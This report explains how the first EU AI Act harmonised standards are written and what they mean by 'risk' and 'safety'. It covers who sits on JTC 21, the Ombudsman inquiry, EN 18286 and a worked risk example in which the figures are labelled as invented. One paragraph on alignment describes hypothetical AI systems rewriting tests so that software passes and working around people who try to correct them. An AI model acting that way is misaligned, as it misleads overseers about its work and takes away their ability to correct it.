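# How the First AI Standards Define Safety, and Whether Those Definitions Will Last

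## What AI standards are and how they acquire legal force

A technical standard is a document in which the members of a standards body agree on requirements, definitions or test methods. Existing standards cover screw threads, paper sizes and how laboratories measure how well a helmet absorbs a blow. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Those for artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern how an organisation develops, tests, documents and supervises its systems. Standards bodies have to give a working meaning to words that lawmakers tend to leave broad, such as "risk", "robustness" and "human oversight".

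In the European Union (EU) these standards carry unusual weight because of the AI Act, a regulation that entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, but it states those duties in general terms. A high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, for example, and the experts on standards committees have to work out what is appropriate and how to check it. A company that follows the resulting standard can then gain a legal presumption that it has met the duty. These experts therefore decide much of what "safe AI" will mean in European practice, possibly for a long time.

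### The standards bodies

Two organisations in Geneva produce most international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers nearly every field, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), which send experts to committees. ISO and IEC run a joint subcommittee for AI called SC 42. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. SC 42's standards include a vocabulary of AI terms, a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, and ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI activities.

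CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members come from 34 countries, including the 27 EU states, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye. When CEN and CENELEC adopt a European standard, every member must make it a national standard unchanged, so all 34 countries have the same text. They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. By July 2026 it had published 18 documents and had 35 in development.

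JTC 21's official scope, given in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, includes considering the adoption of international standards, and SC 42 is the only subcommittee it names. A definition that experts agree on in SC 42 can therefore end up supporting European law. The Commission, the EU's executive, has set the condition that standards for the AI Act should build on international ones only where these are compatible with the Act's own definitions and aims.

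### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, under the New Approach, EU lawmakers have limited product legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The Commission explained how this works for AI in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into the transparency of the process after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory.

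Once the European Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In its public guidance, the Commission describes this presumption of conformity as a shift in the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the product falls short. A provider may still comply in some other way, but then it has to show that it meets the requirements.

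The only AI standard to complete the whole process so far is EN 18286:2026, "Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes". A quality management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and written procedures a company uses to make sure its work meets requirements.

The process begins with a request from the European Commission. The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced that request two years later with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), known by its number, C(2025) 3871. The standards bodies can refuse a request, but if they accept, they also accept detailed instructions about content. C(2025) 3871, for instance, requires the standards to include "objectively verifiable criteria" and test procedures where applicable, and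 to reflect the state of the art. The Commission defined the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that practitioners accept as good practice. It need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental. This instruction is sensible for lifts and pacemakers, but in AI it means that a method can be the best researchers have and still be too new to go into a standard.

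JTC 21, whose composition is in dispute, then drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers, and seven were registered at the time of the reply to the Ombudsman. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. JTC 21 needed its own text on quality management because the Commission had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose.

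A finished draft then goes to public enquiry. The national standards bodies run the consultation, which a presentation published by the Council of the EU describes as open to all interested parties. The draft of EN 18286, then labelled prEN 18286, was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, dates the opening of its enquiry to 30 October 2025. That is consistent with CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which on 23 October announced the enquiry for "the coming weeks" and a temporary faster procedure.

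The members of CEN and CENELEC then approve the standard. For EN 18286, the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 11 June 2026 as the close of formal approval, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists 12 July as the date of adoption. The standard was out by 24 July, when BSI published *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The official announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), came a week later and says "This standard changes everything." The standard had no legal effect yet, because following a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

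The Commission assesses a standard before citing it. For other laws it has often relied on outside consultants, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own AI Office, with help from its research service. The reviewers use a checklist, under which a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. EN 18286 fits that last criterion poorly, because a quality management system places demands on the company, and the enquiry draft has clauses headed "Resources" and "Competence". This is presumably because the article of the Act behind it also addresses providers, not products. The Commission can accept or reject what it receives, but it cannot interfere in the technical content so long as the text fits the law.

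The last step is citation in the Official Journal. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, just under a year after the enquiry opened and almost three and a half years after the first request. Citation also changes the text's legal status. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The Commission reads the judgment narrowly, to mean that a standard becomes part of EU law only on citation, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential.

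### How far the presumption reaches

A standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the legal requirements it covers. Under C(2025) 3871, every harmonised standard must have an "Annex Z" that matches its clauses to provisions of the AI Act and notes any relevant requirements that the standard covers only in part or not at all. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must record the difference and state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers the reader to another standard does not count as covering any requirement.

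In EN 18286, this annex is Annex ZA. BSI and CEN-CENELEC both name Article 17 as the provision the standard supports. That article requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. The enquiry draft has clauses on a strategy for regulatory compliance, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission also wanted the standard to cover most of Article 11, on technical documentation, for which it requested no separate standard.

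"Quality" has a narrow meaning here. According to the draft's introduction, it can be understood as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. A company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to comply with the Act in how it organises its work. The company needs other standards to cover the accuracy of a particular system or people's ability to oversee it, and none of those has been cited in the Official Journal.

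### The ten subjects and the state of the drafts

In C(2025) 3871, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. The table shows each subject with the AI Act article it supports and the main document JTC 21 has listed for it. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and "EN" marks a finished one.

| Subject | Article | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
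| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias |
| Record-keeping through logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) | prEN 18281, for computer vision |
| Robustness | 15(4) | No major draft with this title in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
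| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 | EN 18286:2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing by Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service, reports in its October 2026 update that everything in the table except EN 18286 was still in development. The division of subjects between documents has also changed. An older data sheet from Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in the first part of prEN 18229, and accuracy and robustness in the second. By July 2026, logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, and robustness no longer appeared in any title. The July list covers only major projects, so a robustness draft may well exist under another name.

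CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of 31 August 2025. The high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, with the last of them following a year later, so companies would have had to comply without the standards meant to show them how. On 8 July 2026 the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In its recitals they gave the late standards and slow national preparations as reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The amendment came into force on 27 July, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

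The Act's rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and law enforcement, now apply from 2 December 2027. Its rules for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety legislation, listed in Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028. Following EN 18286 therefore creates a presumption of conformity with a duty that will not bind anyone for another year.

All ten subjects concern high-risk systems. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind the best-known chatbots. Harmonised standards could also give providers of these models a presumption of conformity, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. It points providers instead to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in 2025 that does not give them this presumption.

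### Four meanings of safety

At least four competing conceptions of "safe" AI appear in the standards and the arguments about them.

One definition of safety comes from product law. The EN 18286 draft begins by placing AI systems within the EU's product-safety system, which also governs machinery and toys. In this sense, a product is safe if it does not pose unacceptable risks to people's health or safety when they use it as the maker intended or could have foreseen. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, an unusual requirement for a product. Whether an AI system counts as safe depends largely on its intended purpose, the use the provider says it is for. The Commission has requested standards that reduce risks arising from a system's design and development in view of that purpose.

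Another conception defines risk in terms of what the organisation is trying to achieve. Guidance in iTeh Standards' catalogue of JTC 21 documents is meant to help any organisation that develops or uses AI build risk management into its activities, and the organisation can adapt it to its own context. The risks may include injury to a member of the public, but also a lost contract or a failed project, and managers decide how much of each risk they will accept.

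Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Researchers who study it worry that a programming system told to make software pass its tests might simply rewrite the tests, and that a more capable system might work around the people trying to correct it. The most extreme case is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. The provider's statement of intended purpose is of limited help here, because the trained system may not pursue that purpose. None of the ten subjects in the Commission's request mentions alignment or loss of control. The closest are human oversight, robustness and risk management.

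Finally, safety can mean controlling harmful content, so that a system does not produce certain texts or images. Under the Digital Omnibus, for example, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 prohibited systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals mention data cleaning, training a model to refuse, output filters and abuse detection. Such measures can work well without affecting what else the system does, so a hiring system that never writes an offensive word might still discriminate.

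If the first standards use one of these conceptions in their definitions, it may be difficult to replace later. Lock-in occurs when changing an early choice would take so much work that the choice persists even though a better one is available. To change a standard, companies and regulators would have to revise the procedures, training, contracts and audits they had already built around the first version.

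## Who writes the standards

A definition is easiest to change while it is still a draft, and the experts on JTC 21 and SC 42 are best placed to change it. It is hard to find out who they are. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and under their code of conduct, participants may not reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. Most of what outsiders know comes from a campaign group's search of LinkedIn, a questionnaire JTC 21 gave its members, interviews with experts, and an inquiry by the European Ombudsman.

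### How an expert gets a seat

Experts usually join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as BSI or Germany's DIN. They or their employers pay the body's membership fee and ask to take part in its AI work. Each body has a "mirror committee" that follows JTC 21 and agrees on the country's position. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that any interested person or organisation can register this way and then see the minutes and the list of participants.

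A company with offices in several countries can join the national body in each of them, and so have employees in several delegations at once. Corporate Europe Observatory makes this a central complaint in *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 after interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standards. One interviewee remembered hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that all seven had the same line manager. That is a single anonymous account, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from one company defending each other's comments across delegations.

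Some organisations can take part without going through a national body. EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in European standard-setting. Each group has its own EU-funded organisation, such as the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers. These four organisations can send experts and argue for changes, but they cannot vote. JTC 21 can also give outside projects "liaison" status, as it did in early 2026 for an EU-funded research project on cybersecurity certification.

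National bodies also send the experts to SC 42, where the four European organisations have no automatic right to attend. When Corporate Europe Observatory looked at SC 42, the committee's chair was a vice president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. People who had sat on both committees said that large technology companies were almost the only participants at the international level, but there are no recent figures to check this against.

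### Who holds the pen

JTC 21 drafts standards in working groups, where experts represent themselves or their employers, not their countries. A convenor leads each group and judges whether it has reached consensus. An editor maintains each draft and proposes responses to comments. Standards bodies generally use "consensus" to mean that no important interest still opposes a substantial point. This requires neither unanimity nor a vote, so the outcome depends heavily on who is still objecting at the end and whether the convenor considers the objection substantial.

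A draft often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies send in their internal policies at this stage, and that "those who already have a policy can set the frame." The closer the standard comes to a company's existing policy, the less the company has to change.

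Other experts then comment on the text. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which a JTC 21 task group reviews before publication, the editor proposes an answer to every comment, and anyone who disagrees can ask the group to reconsider it. For the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, the editor circulated answers in December 2025, and experts had until 4 January to object. The group dealt with the objections in meetings on 7 and 9 January, then sent the text to the Commission. A company with several people working on the draft can meet such a deadline more easily than a volunteer who has to read the answers over Christmas.

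Few people seem to write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards.

Some of JTC 21's drafts also began in SC 42. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards, according to a progress chart from CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of the international standards, and six of those editors represented companies. The editor of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, worked for Microsoft and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item.

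An expert who sat on both committees said that US technology companies pushed hard for ISO/IEC 42001 to become the AI Act's quality management standard. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Drafting in SC 42 had evidently given the companies a head start, but they lost, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

### Who votes

The national bodies vote on a finished draft. CEN and CENELEC count the votes in two ways, by the number of members in favour and by the population those members represent. At the public enquiry on EN 18286, which closed at the end of January 2026, the draft fell short on both measures. ETUC reports that the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The editor prepared an answer to each, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March for the ones experts still disputed. The members approved the standard that summer.

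National delegations can stop a text they dislike, but they vote on the document as a whole. A country that objects to one definition has to decide whether it is bad enough to hold up everything else. If the country only sends a comment, the matter goes back to the editor and the working group.

The mirror committees decide how each country votes, and a few national bodies publish the committees' membership. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry made up more than half of the committee in France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 people on the British one. These figures cover only three of the 34 countries, but they are probably the best public evidence of industry's weight in the process, because they come from official lists and concern the committees that control votes.

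Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed on, and cannot simply vote as an employer would like. Delegates still have some discretion. One JTC 21 expert said that a delegate can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object, or support a proposal half-heartedly.

Corporate Europe Observatory also criticised the committee for holding a plenary in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The European Commission replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The venue is weak evidence of what the standards contain.

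### Two counts of the members

To find out who sits on JTC 21 itself, Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others whom members had named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles, for a total of 143 people. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. More than half of the company representatives were European, and nearly a quarter worked for US corporations, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

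In February 2026, however, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. It cited the results of a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched on 14 March 2025. Yet in January 2025 the Commission had written that "industry still represents the majority of participants". The membership is unlikely to have changed that much in the two months before the questionnaire was launched.

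Consultants could explain most of the difference. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped them with companies because they may speak for clients they do not have to name, but a consultant filling in a questionnaire might well answer "independent". In the LinkedIn sample, 65 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If seven of the 24 consultants were counted with them, non-industry members would become the majority. If all 24 were, the non-industry share would be 62%. Representatives of small businesses could also be counted either way.

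Both samples are also incomplete. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered the questionnaire and warns that the sample may not be representative. "More than half" of 146 could be as few as 74 people, who would make up only 38% of the committee if all 49 who did not respond came from industry. This is an extreme case, but experts from large companies may have felt less need to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The 195 also included observers, who do not vote.

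Corporate Europe Observatory missed roughly 50 or more of the more than 200 experts the Commission said were registered. It saw no reason to think that people from some sectors were more likely than others to mention JTC 21 online. I am less sure, because consultants have services to sell and a seat on the committee helps advertise them.

Neither count measures influence, because an editor counts the same as someone who attends one meeting a year. To measure influence, a researcher would have to trace a draft's wording back to the contributions and comments behind it, which are confidential.

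### What it costs to take part

Besides the membership fee, experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels, and the work takes a lot of time. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and attending meetings was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that large corporations usually have more resources than non-profit groups, "even when the latter mobilise everything they can".

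The EU partly funds the four stakeholder organisations. The table lists the yearly grants that the European Commission reported to the Ombudsman, along with each organisation's role in JTC 21. The grants cover all of an organisation's work on standards, not only its work on AI.

| Organisation | Represents | EU grants per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes Working Group 2 |
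| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but is less active |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |

SBS, which represents small businesses, probably holds the most important of these posts. It leads Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and so decides how providers must handle risk. This does not fit well with the idea that a few large companies control everything, though a small AI company may want light requirements just as much as a large one does.

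The Commission also funds individual experts from universities, small companies and civil society. It says EU money offsets most of the four organisations' costs, but its 2025 evaluation of the system found that they still struggle with the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a lack of expertise in standardisation.

Mélanie Gornet, a researcher at Télécom Paris, heard similar things when she interviewed JTC 21 experts for her doctorate. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, Gornet (2025) reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams because their employers can afford it. Academics and people from civil society were often frustrated because they could not find enough time or money for the work. The engineers were under pressure to deliver quickly, and many found the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing.

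Gornet thinks this affects the text. In her view, standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, so the standards largely repeat the ethical principles and legal requirements they were meant to make precise. She proposes writing standards for particular uses of AI, where experts could set specific requirements. She finished her main text in November 2024 and updated it in March 2025, so her criticism applies to drafts earlier than those now going through enquiry.

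### Expertise and its limits

The European Commission defends industry's large role on two grounds. Turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes people who know how the systems work, many of whom are in industry. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a standard they cannot apply would not give them the legal certainty it is supposed to provide.

This is a good argument for including engineers from AI companies on the committee, particularly for a subject such as logging. It is weaker when the committee has to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, because knowing how to build a system does not qualify anyone to decide that. Christine Galvagna of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, raised this problem in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), before the Act was final. She argued that EU policymakers were relying on standards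 for detailed guidance on fundamental rights, while the standards bodies seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to provide it.

Expertise in alignment is harder to find. Besides the four stakeholder organisations, the European Commission names three civil society groups as active participants: 5Rights, which works on children's rights online; Equinet, a network of equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, which examines algorithms for bias and similar problems. None of them works mainly on alignment or loss of control. The Commission lists these groups only as examples, and alignment researchers may well sit on JTC 21 through a national body. The membership list omits employers, so even the Commission could not use it to count those researchers.

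Most of the US companies that Corporate Europe Observatory places on the committee are long-established technology firms, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle and Qualcomm. Google is the only developer of today's leading models on its list, which may be incomplete and does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, open up minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter to the Commission's president, published as *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that CEN and CENELEC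 would have to make technical choices and also "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

The case drew on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, in October 2016, the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org*, the March 2024 judgment that gave the public a right to see harmonised standards, the Court added that the Commission plays a central role in the system. Anjinho found these rulings hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

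Corporate Europe Observatory went further and argued that if the standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them and how. The European Commission accepted its duty to monitor but kept to its narrow reading of the judgment. Anjinho thought the judgment left the matter open. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

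The two sides also disagreed about whether JTC 21 should follow the rules for the European Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but not to disclosing them, since a Microsoft employee could keep their seat and be listed publicly with their employer's name. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. These organizations make money by selling standards, and it is not obvious why a list of names and employers would reduce sales.

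Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

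Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. If the Commission does act on them, it could still affect the unfinished standards for nine subjects.

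## How the standards define risk

Among the nine subjects that still lack a finished standard, risk management probably matters most, because other drafts depend on it. The logging draft adopts parts of the risk management draft, prEN 18228, as its own requirements. The cybersecurity draft helps a provider identify certain risks, which the provider then handles through its overall risk management. Any harm that falls outside prEN 18228's definition of "risk" will therefore probably get little attention in the other standards.

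JTC 21 could choose between two established definitions of risk, one about an organisation's goals and one about harm to people.

### Two definitions

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation using the guideline. The effect can be good or bad, so the possibility that a product sells better than planned also counts as a risk. Two of SC 42's standards apply this idea to AI. ISO/IEC 23894 explains how to apply ISO 31000 to AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI activities, shortens the definition to "effect of uncertainty".

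The product-safety definition of risk comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to address safety in their standards. The guide defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Article 3(2) of the AI Act uses almost the same wording. Engineers have long assessed machines this way. According to the summary of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), they estimate a risk from the severity of the harm, people's exposure to the hazard and how often hazardous events occur.

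Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and the software has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with gaps in their employment. Under ISO 31000, the company starts with its own objectives, such as revenue and reputation. Suppose it expects a 2% chance per year of a lawsuit costing €500,000, or an average loss of €10,000 a year. Retraining the software would cost €60,000. (All figures about this software are invented.) Managers might reasonably buy insurance and leave the software unchanged.

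Under the product-safety definition, the harm is the applicants' loss of a fair chance at a job. That harm is the same whether or not anyone sues, and the company's insurance does not reduce it.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. If a company makes fair treatment one of its objectives, the applicants' losses count as risks under ISO 31000. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess what their AI systems could do to individuals and societies. But the organisation still weighs the results against its other aims and decides how much they matter. The AI Act does not give that choice to providers of high-risk systems, who have to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights even when this is bad for business.

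### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, because of "foundational differences" between the standard's concept of risk and the Act's. It also said that the two management systems have different overall objectives.

*prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, from adamleonsmith's newsletter on AI standards, reports that the AI Office indicated as early as May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the final Act. It also notes that a harmonised standard may not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions, such as choosing from a list of controls, and that ISO/IEC 42001 contains such a list.

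Although ISO/IEC 42001 already covers harm to individuals through its impact assessment, adding a short European supplement would have left companies with two meanings of "risk" in one system. Article 17 requires the quality management system to include the risk management system described in Article 9, which deals only with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An auditor would have had to work out which meaning each procedure used.

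The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue, has separate clauses for two kinds of risk. One covers risks to the functioning of the quality management system, and the other, in the part about the product, covers "actions to address risks". An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so companies can reuse some of the work they have already done for that standard.

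JTC 21 also decided to write its own risk management standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the committee turned down joint development with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

Organisational risk still has a place in European standards, though. According to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the international standard went to public enquiry in Europe on 20 November 2025, and publication is planned for January 2028. If the members approve it, ISO/IEC 42001 will become a European standard, but that alone would not give anyone a presumption of conformity.

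The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, contains both senses of risk. The text published by iTeh Standards repeats the AI Act's definition of risk, then defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption from an incident, with a note about harm to an organisation. If someone steals the hiring company's model, the company suffers a loss but the applicants may not. The theft is still a cybersecurity risk under prEN 18282, though it may not count as a risk under prEN 18228.

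### The steps in prEN 18228

JTC 21 sent the draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), to public enquiry in May 2026. Its introduction says that it follows "product-safety-focused risk management", and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". A one-page annex deals with ISO 31000. Some of the draft's vocabulary comes from medical device standards. For example, "risk management file", meaning the records that the process produces, comes from ISO 14971. There has been a dispute over whether that standard's approach to acceptable risk complies with EU law.

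The free sample of the draft stops on page 13 of 71, partway through the definitions. The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, quotes three of the missing definitions. Only the headings of the steps are public, though Article 9 of the AI Act determines much of what the steps have to contain.

The provider first describes what could go wrong. The table applies each term to the hiring software.

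| Term | Meaning | In the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation | Ranking applicants for warehouse jobs |
| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | A use outside that purpose that people's behaviour, or interaction with other systems, could foreseeably bring about | An employer uses the ranking to decide whom to dismiss |
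| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model has learned to mark down gaps in employment |
| Risk scenario | Presumably, the events that lead from the hazard to people's exposure | The employer's recruiters read only the top-ranked applications |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | Someone who took three years off to raise a child applies |
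| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or interference with their fundamental rights | The applicant is qualified but misses an interview because of the gap |

The provider's description of the intended purpose matters a great deal because the provider judges the other items in relation to it. A note explains that misuse can be unintentional, and the definition's reference to interaction with other systems explicitly includes other AI systems. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts as harm only when it can lead to injury, damage to health or interference with rights.

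The provider then estimates each risk by judging its probability and severity. Suppose 20,000 people apply through the software each year, and 2,000 of them have a gap in their employment. The software wrongly rejects 15% of these 2,000, or 300 people, which is 1.5% of all applicants. The provider rates the severity as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, because losing a job opportunity is serious but people can apply elsewhere.

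The provider then evaluates the risk by comparing the estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. Say the provider has decided to accept harm of severity 3 to at most 0.2% of applicants, or 40 people a year. The estimate is far above that limit, so the provider has to control the risk.

Article 9 of the AI Act sets the order in which a provider should address risks. The provider should first remove or reduce them through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it should add protective measures where appropriate. It should also inform the organisations that use the system and, where appropriate, train them. The draft's "hierarchy of risk control" section presumably follows the same order. In the example, the provider first retrains the model without information about employment gaps, then adds a step in which a recruiter rereads rejected applications.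 Warning employers about the problem would come last in the hierarchy.

| Invented figures | Before controls | After retraining | After retraining and rereading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a gap | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share wrongly rejected | 15% | 3% | 1% |
| People harmed per year | 300 | 60 | 20 |
| Probability per applicant (*p*) | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Severity (*s*) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
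| *p* × *s* | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Provider's limit | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Acceptable? | No | No | Yes |

Multiplying probability by severity is a common way to combine them, but neither the Act's definition nor the draft's introduction requires it. Multiplication treats a harm of severity 4 as twice as bad as one of severity 2, which is hard to justify when the numbers only stand for words such as "moderate" and "serious". Many companies instead use a grid of probability and severity categories.

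After the controls, the residual risk is that 20 people a year still lose a fair chance at a job. Under the draft, the provider evaluates residual risk for each individual risk and then for the system as a whole, with a separate process for setting the overall criteria. The second evaluation can change the result. If the software also misreads foreign diplomas and wrongly rejects another 30 people, each problem is within the limit of 40, but together they affect 50.

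Finally, the provider collects and reviews information before and after the system goes on the market, and acts on what it learns. It might discover that recruiters skip the rereading in busy weeks. The share of wrongful rejections would then rise back towards 3%, and the provider would have to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

### Who decides what is acceptable

In the example, the result depends on the provider's chosen limit of 0.2%. With a limit of 2%, the original software would have passed without any controls. The draft states that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It requires providers to establish "objective criteria", but a criterion can be objective, meaning that anyone can check whether a system meets it, and still be far too lenient.

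Not setting a level makes sense because the same standard has to work for exam grading, border control and hiring, and no single number would suit all three. Other standards or regulations can impose specific methods on a particular kind of system, as the draft's introduction notes. The draft also has about four pages on how providers should set their criteria, roughly twice as many as on estimating risk, and an annex on the evidence for those criteria. These pages may limit what a provider can choose, but they are not in the public sample.

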